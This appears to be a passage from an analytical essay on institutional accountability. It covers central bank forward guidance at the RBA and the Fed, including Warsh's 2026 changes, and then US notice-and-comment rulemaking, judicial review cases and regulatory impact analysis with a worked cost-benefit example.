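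In October 2021 new figures showed underlying inflation back at 2.1%, and traders bet on an early interest rate rise. The RBA stopped defending its bond target and formally dropped it on 2 November. Philip Lowe, the governor, still said that the data and forecasts did not warrant a rise in 2022. On 3 May 2022, after inflation had reached 5.1%, the RBA raised its rate to 0.35%. By November 2023 the rate was 4.35%.

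The RBA's decision to raise rates matched one part of its guidance but not another. The bank waited for inflation to return to the target range, as it had said it would. But it had also said that it expected no rise before 2024, and it raised rates about two years earlier. Lowe had presented the date as a forecast that depended on the inflation condition, though many borrowers took it as a promise.

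In November 2022 Lowe told a Senate hearing that he was sorry for people who had acted on what the RBA said and now regretted it. The government had already ordered an independent review of the bank, and it did not extend Lowe's term, which ended in 2023. The guidance was only one of several complaints, but people without economic training could see that it had gone wrong. The episode comes close to accountability in Bovens's strict sense, because Lowe had to explain himself and faced something like a sanction.

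The guidance may also have delayed the rise in interest rates. Rate increases take a year or more to have their full effect, and a bank that waits for actual inflation will act later than one that responds to forecasts. But the RBA's forecasts were wrong too. In November 2021 it expected underlying inflation of only about 2.5% in 2023, so it would probably have waited even without the guidance. New Zealand's central bank began raising rates in October 2021, seven months before the RBA, and inflation there still reached 7.3%. Raising rates earlier would probably have helped Australia, but not enough to prevent the surge in inflation.

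### The Federal Reserve's late response to inflation

The Fed gave its guidance after years of inflation mostly below 2%. In August 2020 it announced that after such periods it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. In September the FOMC said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero until the economy had reached maximum employment, inflation had risen to 2%, and inflation was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. Two members dissented, Robert Kaplan because he wanted more freedom to change course and Neel Kashkari because he wanted a firmer commitment.

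Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure passed 2% in March 2021 and was close to 6% by December. In its December statement the FOMC acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time, but it still expected to keep its policy rate near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment, although unemployment had fallen to about 4%. It had also planned to wind down its bond purchases before raising rates. It first raised the rate on 16 March 2022, by a quarter point, and by July 2023 the rate was above 5%.

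The December statement is the clearest evidence from these three cases that guidance can delay a needed change. The committee accepted that its inflation test had been met but still waited for the other test to be met. Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, argue in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (2023) that the guidance and the new strategy contributed to the late response. The investment research firm TrendMacro is harsher, claiming that both the Fed and Silicon Valley Bank came to rely on the Fed's mistaken guidance.

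The Fed's defenders can point out that the FOMC had said it would adjust its policy if risks emerged that could stop it from reaching its goals, so it could have raised rates in 2021 without breaking its word. It waited largely because it expected inflation to fade on its own. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, also argued in 2022 that guidance had made the response faster. After officials began to signal rate rises in the autumn of 2021, the yield on two-year government bonds rose by about half a percentage point by the end of the year. Waller thought this had much the same effect on financial markets as two quarter-point rate rises.

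Both points have some merit, and the mistaken forecast probably mattered more than the guidance. But because of the guidance, the FOMC needed more than enough evidence to justify higher rates. Its members also had to be willing to announce that they were abandoning a plan investors had relied on.

The guidance was of limited use for holding the Fed to account. Critics could easily show that inflation had met the guidance's condition, but the FOMC had put no number on "maximum employment", so only its members could say when the economy had reached it. In May 2022, when inflation was above 8%, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as chair by 80 votes to 19. In 2025 the Fed dropped the strategy of aiming for inflation above 2%, and Powell conceded that there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that followed its adoption.

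### The Fed drops its guidance in 2026

Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, wanted to give up forward guidance altogether. "I don't believe in forward guidance," he told senators at his confirmation hearing in April 2026, as quoted in Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*.

At Warsh's first meeting as chair, on 17 June, the FOMC kept its rate at 3.5–3.75% and removed all forward guidance from its statement. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), some members thought guidance was wrong for the moment, while others thought the Fed should not give it at all.

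Warsh also submitted no interest rate projection for the "dot plot", which left 18 dots instead of 19 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). The plot is a quarterly chart on which each of the 19 Fed officials who attend FOMC meetings anonymously marks the interest rate he or she thinks will be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. The Fed began publishing officials' economic projections in 2007 and added the dots in 2012.

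Investors still reacted to the remaining dots. Nine of the 18 officials expected at least one rate rise in 2026 to be appropriate, and Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach* (2026) reported that this pushed share prices down and bond yields up. Rugaber reported that the yield on two-year government bonds rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the next day. Warsh played down the dots, saying that his colleagues had submitted them in pencil, with big erasers.

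Warsh then set up five task forces to review how the Fed works. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) names the leaders of the communications task force as Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington, and two former central bank governors, Arminio Fraga of Brazil and Mervyn King of the UK. Warsh expected that task force to cover press conferences, the dots, meetings, minutes and transcripts, and he hoped most or all of the five would finish by the end of the year. *Fed Delivers an October Surprise on Strategy, Not Politics* (Daly, 2026) reports that on 28 October he said they would still deliver their findings by then.

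Other changes came before the findings. *美联储重磅改革落地* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that question time at press conferences has fallen from about 45 minutes to about 30. On 12 November the Fed announced that its October 2027 meeting would be "dedicated to the discussion of broad monetary policy strategy issues" (Cloud Y, *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule*, 2026). The FOMC will not vote on interest rates at that meeting or issue a statement afterwards. From 2028 it plans to vote six times a year, down from eight.

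In July, Warsh argued for fewer FOMC meetings, saying this would let more data accumulate between decisions and give staff more time for strategic questions (Central Banking, *Warsh called for fewer FOMC meetings in July*).

### Whether the Fed should say less or explain more

Warsh has two main arguments against guidance. The first is that it constrains policymakers when they need to decide, and the Fed's experience in 2021 supports him. The second is that it can make market prices less informative. Warsh regards these prices as probably the most important source of information for central bankers, because they combine many investors' views of the economy. If investors mostly repeat what the Fed has told them, the Fed learns little from the prices. He would like investors to study economic data and spend less time guessing how the Fed will respond.

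But investors in two-year bonds have to guess what the Fed will do, because its decisions largely determine what those bonds are worth. If the Fed gives them less guidance, they may study the chair's tone of voice even more closely. The uncertainty may also raise borrowing costs. George Pearkes, an investment strategist, told Rugaber that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without guidance.

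Events since June do not settle the matter. The FOMC raised its rate by a quarter point in September. The economist Robin Brooks had predicted the rise, but wrote in *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh* (Brooks, 2026) that he had not expected a unanimous vote. In late October, market prices implied an 84% chance of another rise in December. So investors have managed without guidance from the chair, but they still have the dots, and nobody yet knows how they would do without those.

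A central bank may be unable to avoid giving forward guidance. While Powell was still chair, three FOMC members dissented over wording that suggested the next move would be a rate cut. *Warsh’s Forward Guidance Paradox* recounts that the dissenters regarded keeping the wording as guidance, and Powell regarded removing it as guidance too. The economist Martin Barnes, writing as a guest in Kotok (2026), *The Fed*, supports Warsh and opposes precise triggers for rate changes because there are always other factors to consider. He says the Fed can issue a statement if markets misread its intentions, but a statement that corrects what markets expect the Fed to do is also forward guidance.

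Warsh has withheld forecasts of what the Fed will do and has also declined to elaborate on its past decisions. In June a reporter asked why the FOMC had not raised rates, given what it had said about inflation in its statement, and what it would need to see before raising them. Warsh replied that he had "nothing more to say than the statement itself". Asked about his reaction function, he warned that his answer would be "very unsatisfactory" and talked about the Fed's credibility. In July the FOMC voted 9–3 to leave rates unchanged, and the Washington Examiner's *Fed’s transparency playbook changing under Warsh* (2026) reported frustration in the media and markets that he would not explain the decision.

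A central bank can explain today's decision without forecasting the next one. The MPC could say why it raised rates in November without promising anything about December. Warsh's arguments against guidance do not justify withholding an explanation of the current decision, because such an explanation does not constrain later decisions as a promise can. The reason he gave for saying so little was that markets' unfiltered reaction to a statement is more useful than his improvising on it. That is a fair argument against improvising, but the FOMC could have put a fuller explanation in the statement itself.

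The Fed still explains some of its thinking. Revell (2026) reported in *Fed policymakers' inflation worries weighed on rate cut outlook* that the minutes of the June meeting, published three weeks later, set out scenarios in which officials would raise or cut rates, depending on tariffs, demand from AI investment and the conflict in the Middle East. These scenarios give part of a reaction function without committing the FOMC to a date.

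Several former officials want more of this kind of explanation, especially if the FOMC votes less often. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) summarises interviews they gave to The New York Times. William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, said a committee that meets very often can explain less because its next decision will soon show what it thinks. Kohn, who had blamed the 2020 guidance for part of the Fed's delay, argued that clearer signals could help the Fed avoid emergency meetings and unusually large rate changes, since investors cannot prepare for worries that officials never voice. His two positions are compatible because officials can voice a worry without promising to wait for a particular condition.

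*The Fed's Five Task Forces*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, makes the most specific proposals. Seven of its 22 recommendations call for the Fed to disclose more. One is to publish each official's rate projection next to the same official's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. The Fed already collects all of these, but readers cannot tell which inflation forecast belongs to which rate projection.

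Suppose an official projects a rate of 4% at the end of the year and expects inflation of 2.5%. Inflation turns out to be 3.5%, and she still votes for 4%. She looks reliable if readers see only her dot, because she voted for the rate she projected. If they also see her inflation forecast, they can tell that an extra point of inflation made no difference to her vote, and can ask why. An official who departs from her dot would look erratic if readers saw only the dot, but she may be responding sensibly to an economy she did not expect.

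Money and Banking also recommends that the Fed name the official behind each dot, and predicts that the FOMC would resist this most. The research on transcripts gives some reason for caution, since newer members conformed more once they expected outsiders to read their words. Matching each official's rate projection to the same official's economic forecasts, without naming anyone, would avoid most of that risk. Readers could still see how rate projections varied with forecasts, though they could not hold a particular official to what she projected.

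The FOMC's next decision is due on 9 December. In September the median dot implied two rate rises in 2026, and the committee has made one. If it leaves rates unchanged, the public will see that it departed from that projection, but will not be able to tell from the dots whether officials changed their forecasts or their views on how to respond.

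## Notice and comment as a duty to answer objections in court-reviewed records

Kevin Warsh could decline to elaborate on the FOMC's June decision, but a US agency that writes a binding rule must answer significant objections from the public. If it ignores one or answers it badly, people harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike the rule down.

### From proposal to judicial review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out the steps for notice and comment. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) described the purpose of the APA's rulemaking section as guaranteeing the public an opportunity to take part.

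The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice describes the proposed rule and cites the law that authorises it. The agency must then let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering these, it publishes the final rule with "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act counts both as rulemaking (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025).

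Judges have added much to this short text. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, ruled in *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* that an agency must disclose the data behind its proposal, since people cannot criticise evidence they have not seen. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected in 2008 that the APA's text does not require this, but the duty remains.

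Agencies must also reply to significant comments, which the D.C. Circuit has described as those that raise a relevant point and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted them. An agency must answer a letter showing that it got the price of a pollution filter wrong, but it can ignore one that merely calls its rule a disgrace. Because of these demands, the required "concise" statement often runs to hundreds of pages.

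If somebody sues, the last step is judicial review. The court works from the administrative record, which contains the proposal, the data, the comments, the replies and the final statement. It can set the rule aside if the agency broke the procedure or exceeded its powers, or if the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". To decide whether it was arbitrary or capricious, the court examines whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally.

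### Only the reasons given at the time

A court applying this test considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the managers of a utility company. The managers had bought preferred shares in the company while the SEC was reviewing plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said judges had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

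In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the judicial precedents the SEC had relied on did not support its order. There might have been other good grounds for it, but the Court refused to uphold the order on any ground the SEC had not relied on. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time citing its experience of reorganisations and the aims of the statute. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

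The SEC still got its way under the *Chenery* rule, but the officials who held the power had to commit themselves to a reason and could not leave their lawyers to find a better one after somebody sued. Officials who know this have a motive to test their reasons before publishing them. The rule governs when a reason is given and who gives it, not whether it is sincere. A court will usually accept a sound reason that the agency published at the time, even if the officials also had other reasons.

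### The seatbelt case

The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review concerns car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards under a law Congress passed in 1966 to reduce road deaths. In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. They could choose either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the door and close around the occupant. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The requirement was to begin with large cars in the 1982 model year.

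Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and the next month his new transportation secretary reopened the matter, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. Later that year NHTSA rescinded the requirement. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

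State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the decision. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that a rule is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
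- gave one too implausible to pass for a difference of view or the product of expertise.

NHTSA had failed to consider an obvious alternative. If detachable belts would not work, it could have required airbags instead, which it still regarded as effective. "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option," White wrote. The industry's lawyers offered reasons against that option, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. Under the *Chenery* rule these came too late, because NHTSA had not given them itself. All nine justices agreed on this point.

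The justices split 5–4 over the belts. Drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits had used automatic belts 84% of the time and manual belts 34% of the time. NHTSA gave this little weight, because the Rabbits would not start unless the automatic belt was fastened and their buyers were not typical. The Court left that judgement to the agency. But the majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Somebody who forgets a manual belt goes without it, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, so there was reason to expect these people to wear automatic belts more often. NHTSA also had not properly explained why it rejected automatic belts that occupants could loosen but not detach.

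The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration, without ordering it to require airbags or keep the old rule. The agency could still rescind the rule again if it could explain why, but it did not do so. According to a later Department of Justice brief, the standard came to require passive restraints in the front seats of all new cars and again let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts.

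Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who disagreed with the majority about the belts, thought the policy had changed because voters had elected a president from a different party. He considered this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits, within the limits Congress had set. The majority did not deny that elections may change policy, but it required a reasoned analysis of the change. The Court made clear in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that this requirement is modest. An agency needs good reasons for its new policy but does not have to prove them better than the reasons for the old one.

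This division of labour is sensible because judges know little about seatbelts but can tell when an agency has skipped an option its own evidence supports. But an agency with good lawyers may learn to mention every option without taking any of them seriously.

### A false reason and a missing answer

The Supreme Court looked more closely at officials' motives in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court applied the same test to his decision, although it was not a notice-and-comment rule.

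But internal documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department made its request only after they asked it to. The Court voted five to four to send the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". It also found that the evidence could have supported adding the question, so the decision failed because the reason was false, not because the policy was indefensible. The administration soon dropped the question as the deadline for printing the forms approached.

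The case shows that courts sometimes care whether an official's stated justification is what actually caused the decision, but they rarely get the chance to check. The challengers had obtained emails and testimony from outside the usual record, and Chief Justice John Roberts stressed how unusual the circumstances were. An official who left less evidence could probably give the same justification and win.

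In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan while litigation continued, because the challengers would probably win their argument that the agency had not answered an objection raised in comments. The EPA had issued a single plan for 23 states to reduce pollution that drifts across state borders and forms ozone. Commenters had warned that some states might drop out, and that the EPA might then need to recalculate which pollution controls were worth their cost. Courts later put parts of the scheme on hold, and 12 states fell outside it. The EPA had said that its plan could continue in the remaining states, but had not explained why the same controls would still make sense there.

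Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the critics had barely raised the objection. She added that the EPA had used nationwide data to choose the controls, so the number of states made little difference. If she was right, the duty to answer comments let opponents stop a large programme over a gap in its paperwork. Companies that can pay lawyers to write hundreds of pages of comments are best placed to find such gaps.

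### Whose comments change rules

Agencies could answer every comment and still do what they had planned. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether this happens in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They examined more than 30 rules that four federal agencies had issued between 1994 and 2001, along with almost 1,700 comments. For each rule, they judged whether the final version called for more or less regulation than the proposal, then checked whether the change matched what the commenters had asked for.

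Rules tended to move in the direction businesses wanted. Comments from others, including public interest groups, had no clear effect. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. In a separate study of 40 rules, also from 2006, Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies often changed rules when commenters broadly agreed on what they wanted.

These rules had attracted little public attention, so the results may not carry over to famous disputes. An agency may also have changed a rule because a business sent better evidence, which is what the procedure is for. Marissa Martino Golden's smaller 1998 study of 11 rules had found that businesses sent most of the comments but did not dominate the outcomes. Later work on financial rules by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that wealthier organisations commented more and had more success in changing the text. On balance,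 comments seem to change rules, and most of all for organisations that can pay for expert readers.

Ordinary citizens mostly take part through mass campaigns, in which a group writes a letter and thousands of supporters send it under their own names. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016 and found that the EPA was less likely to change its rules in response to these campaigns than in response to other comments.

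In notice and comment, agencies weigh reasons rather than votes, although this looks undemocratic. If 50,000 people send the same argument, the agency still has one argument to answer. The number of letters may indicate how strongly people feel, but those who choose to write are a poor guide to what the whole public thinks, and the letters may be fake. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2017 to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A college student had used software to send more than seven million of them, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million more. AI can now word each fake letter differently, which makes duplicates harder to spot.

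### The charge that it is theatre

E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre in *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* (1992). He called it "a highly stylized process" that displays the essence of something that really happens elsewhere. In his view, an agency that sincerely wants to hear from the public holds informal meetings, floats ideas in speeches or sets up advisory committees well before it publishes a proposal. By the time it invites comments, it is mainly building a record to show a court.

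Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found good evidence for this in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA published a proposed rule, it had on average 84 informal contacts about it with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. As with the FOMC's pre-meetings, much of the real discussion took place where few outsiders could follow it.

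Notice and comment can constrain agencies even when it is a performance for a court. An agency that strikes a private deal with an industry must later defend the result in public, against opponents who have seen its data, with reasons that a judge may review. If the agency expects a deal to fail that review, it may not make the deal. Research on comments would miss this effect, because the agency would have changed its proposal before anyone commented.

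Elliott's research suggests that judges' demands can make a practical difference. In 1990 he and Peter Schuck reported that when appeals courts sent decisions back to agencies, the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases. In the rest, the agency presumably found a better explanation for much the same decision, as the SEC had done in *Chenery*, or made only small concessions. Elliott is probably right that the comment period is a poor way to consult the public and works better as preparation for a lawsuit.

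### How often agencies lose

The threat of a lawsuit only matters if agencies sometimes lose. Earlier studies, most of them covering many kinds of decisions, found that agencies won about 70% of the time. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021), by the litigation director of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, uses the institute's record of challenges to the first Trump administration's policies. Of 278 cases that ended in a ruling or a withdrawal, the administration won 65, or 23%. It did worst with rules that delayed earlier rules, winning only 6% of those cases.

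The comparison with 70% somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Davis Noll left out routine lawsuits, such as individual immigration cases, and counted it as a loss when an agency withdrew a policy after being sued. But excluding those withdrawals raises the win rate only to 26%. The administration did better before Republican-appointed judges, but still much worse than the historical norm, so hostile judges do not explain the result.

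The institute's lawyers have also opposed many of these policies, so a broader sample is useful. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, starts from all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration. Major rules are mostly those with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million.

| | Share of major rules |
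|---|---|
| Challenged in court, all agencies | 21% |
| Challenged, EPA | 76% |
| Fully upheld, of 320 that courts ruled on | 49% |
| Fully upheld, Clinton administration | 63% |
| Fully upheld, first Trump administration | 31% |

Judges appointed by Republican presidents upheld major rules as often as those appointed by Democrats. The figures also imply that courts found fault with fewer than one in ten major rules, because most were never challenged. That might mean agencies explained most rules well, or that few people had the money or motive to sue.

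Legal limits on agencies' powers mattered at least as much as the duty to give reasons in the first Trump administration's court defeats. A tally in Bloomberg Law attributed 78 defeats to inadequate explanations and 26 to failures of notice and comment, but Davis Noll found that the largest group by far involved agencies exceeding the powers Congress had given them.

### The charge that it is slow

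The risk of losing in court may also slow agencies down or stop them from writing rules at all, a problem legal scholars call "ossification". Mashaw, who values reason-giving more than most, and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats in court had pushed NHTSA away from writing safety standards and towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend legally but did less for safety. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to produce a standard.

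The Yackees doubted that the problem was general. In a 2010 study of federal rules from 1983 to 2006, they found little sign that procedural requirements had stopped agencies from issuing rules in reasonable time. Workplace safety standards are also an extreme case, because the law requires more evidence for them than the APA does. But a count of finished rules leaves out the rules that agencies never attempted, which were Mashaw and Harfst's main worry.

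Under *State Farm*, courts apply the same test to repeals as to new rules, so a new government cannot quickly undo what its predecessor took years to justify. The delay makes rules more stable, but whether that is a benefit depends partly on what one thinks of the predecessor's rules.

### The good-cause exception

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds "good cause" to believe that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must state this finding and briefly explain it in the rule. The 1947 manual gave the example of an air crash investigation that shows that new safety rules are needed immediately.

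Agencies that use the exception often invite comments later. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency says it will consider comments and issue a revised version. A direct final rule takes effect after a comment period unless somebody objects, in which case the agency normally withdraws it and starts again with a proposal.

Agencies often use the good cause exception. A GAO study of rules issued from 2003 to 2010, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that agencies had issued 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal. They cited good cause for 77% of those major rules, or about 27% of all major rules. Agencies also failed to respond to comments on roughly a third of the major rules they issued as interim final rules.

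Courts say they read the good-cause exception narrowly. They have accepted it for helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months, and for an emergency vaccination rule during the Covid-19 pandemic. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2012, when the EPA wanted to give a truck-engine maker quick relief from the cost of a rule. The court said that otherwise an agency would have good cause whenever a regulation caused a manufacturer some hardship.

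### The 2025 memorandum and the courts' response

On 9 April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception to notice and comment to repeal regulations that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions. One of the ten is *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court faulted the EPA for leaving a comment unanswered. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* argues that keeping a plainly unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

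The second argument has some force when a court has already struck down a rule, because the agency has nothing left to decide and comments cannot change the outcome. However, the memorandum also covers rules that the agency considers unlawful but no court has ruled on. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that whether a regulation is defective is a question worth public comment. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) adds that even an agency that is right about the law may have several ways to fix the problem, such as repealing only part of the rule.

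Few agencies have relied on the memorandum's theory so far, so courts have had few chances to rule on it. In a related case in 2025, a federal court in Texas rejected the government's claim that it could skip comment when it adopted a new reading of a statute. But in 2026 the D.C. Circuit excused an agency that had not fully explained a change of position, because the court agreed that the law left the agency no choice.

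Agencies have avoided comment in other ways too. The Energy Department repealed a limit on water flow from showerheads a week after the president ordered it to, and gave the order as its only explanation. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the limit. But in December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that a presidential order was not a sufficient reason for agencies to stop authorising wind farms. Here the duty to give reasons conflicted with democratic direction, since the agencies were following an elected president's order and lost because they could not say why it was a good idea. A supporter of the ruling could answer that Congress, which wrote the APA, is also elected.

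Another court rejected a claim that an exception for foreign affairs covered new rules on immigration appeals, because that reading would exempt almost every immigration rule. The government has appealed. Administrations of both parties have tried to avoid notice and comment. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in the South, ruled against a Biden administration direct final rule on gas stoves and other cooking appliances, writing that the administration had tried to dodge public controversy. The judges ordered the Energy Department to reconsider (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*).

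It is unclear whether agencies now skip comment more often than before. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of final rules in the first months of Trump's second term had no notice and comment. That is no higher than the GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of rules. The bigger change may be in which rules skip comment. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has abandoned its 1971 policy of inviting comments on rules about grants and benefits even where the APA did not require it. *Toward a More Accessible and Accountable Administrative State* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that only months earlier, the government's own advisers on administrative procedure had recommended that agencies invite public participation even when they had good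 cause to skip the usual steps.

Timing may help agencies more than any legal theory. In July 2025 the EPA issued an interim final rule that immediately delayed pollution limits for iron and steel plants. Environmental groups sued that month, arguing that the agency had no good cause. The EPA took comments and issued a final version in December. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026 because, even if the EPA had lacked good cause, the court could no longer provide meaningful relief. The plants benefited from the delay from the first day, and critics could comment only on a rule already in force, when the agency had less reason to change its mind.

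Agencies that lose in court may also face weaker consequences. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows judges to cancel a rule for everyone. If the Court says it does not, an agency that skipped comment could lose a case and still enforce its rule against people who had not sued.

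## Regulatory impact statements as an account of costs and alternatives

In a regulatory impact statement, an agency has to compare its proposal with other options and estimate what each would cost and achieve, even if no outsider raises an objection during notice and comment. American officials call the document a regulatory impact analysis, and officials in the UK and the EU call it an impact assessment.

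Regulatory impact statements have similar contents everywhere. According to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory analysis and regulatory reform*, US laws and executive orders (a president's written instructions to agencies) require an agency to identify the problem and judge how serious it is, examine a wide range of alternatives, assess their costs and benefits, and regulate only when the benefits justify the costs.

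### A worked example

A hypothetical rule would require factories to fit filters that cost $400 million a year and prevent 40 deaths a year. The agency values each death prevented at $13 million, close to what US agencies have used in recent years. The benefits are 40 × $13 million = $520 million, so the net benefit is $120 million a year.

Economists estimate the $13 million from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. It is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death.

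The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Benefits per year | Costs per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths prevented | $520m | $400m | +$120m |
| 20 deaths prevented | $260m | $400m | −$140m |
| 40 deaths prevented, but left unpriced | Not counted | $400m | −$400m |
| 40 deaths prevented 20 years later, discounted at 3% a year | $288m | $400m | −$112m |
| 40 deaths prevented 20 years later, discounted at 1% a year | $426m | $400m | +$26m |

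The estimate of 40 deaths depends on how much pollution the filters remove, how many people breathe it and how much it raises their risk of dying. A scientist working for the factories or for a health charity can check each step and challenge the estimate on the evidence. The rule breaks even at about 31 deaths, so critics who think the true number is 35 have no reason to oppose it on these grounds. An engineer can check the $400 million by asking what filters cost.

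Evidence cannot settle some of the other choices. Economists can improve their estimates of what people pay to avoid risk, but they cannot measure whether a death at 80 should count as much as a death at eight. Nor can they measure how far to discount future benefits relative to present ones. If the filters prevent cancers that would have killed people 20 years later, the rule's costs exceed its benefits at a discount rate of 3%, but its benefits slightly exceed its costs at 1%. A reader who saw only the final figure would not know that the choice of rate had determined the result.

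The total also does not show who bears the cost. It would be $400 million whether millions of customers each paid a few dollars more or the main employer in several towns closed.

Leaving the prevented deaths unpriced has the largest effect. The filters still save 40 lives a year, but the rule now appears to lose $400 million. An agency may have a decent reason for not pricing them, such as doubts about the evidence, but if it then compares costs with only the remaining benefits, it in effect values those lives at zero. It could instead report that the rule is worth its cost if preventing a death is worth at least $10 million, and let readers judge.

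In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which it had estimated in dollars for many years. It argued that its earlier estimates had implied more certainty than the science allowed, but it still reported the effects on companies in dollars. Uncertainty is a better reason for publishing a wide range of estimates than for publishing none.

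An agency can also mislead readers by leaving out an option. Suppose a simpler filter would cost $150 million a year and prevent 30 deaths. Its net benefit would be $390 million − $150 million = $240 million, twice that of the agency's proposal. The stronger filter prevents ten more deaths for an extra $250 million, or $25 million each, far more than the agency's value of $13 million. If the statement omits the simpler filter, every figure in it can be correct even though the agency chose the worse rule. The Supreme Court objected to a similar omission in the seatbelt case, where regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone.

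### The White House as reviewer

Few citizens would notice a gap in an agency's analysis, so governments have set up specialist bodies to check it. In the United States, a White House office called the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) does this. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send OIRA their significant draft rules, with a full analysis of those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule and can return it with written reasons. The agency must later disclose the changes it made at OIRA's request.

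For three decades OIRA did not review rules from independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had more legal protection from the president. President Trump extended the review to them in February 2025. His order covers the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks but exempts its monetary policy, so the FOMC does not have to send the White House an analysis of the costs and benefits of an interest rate rise.

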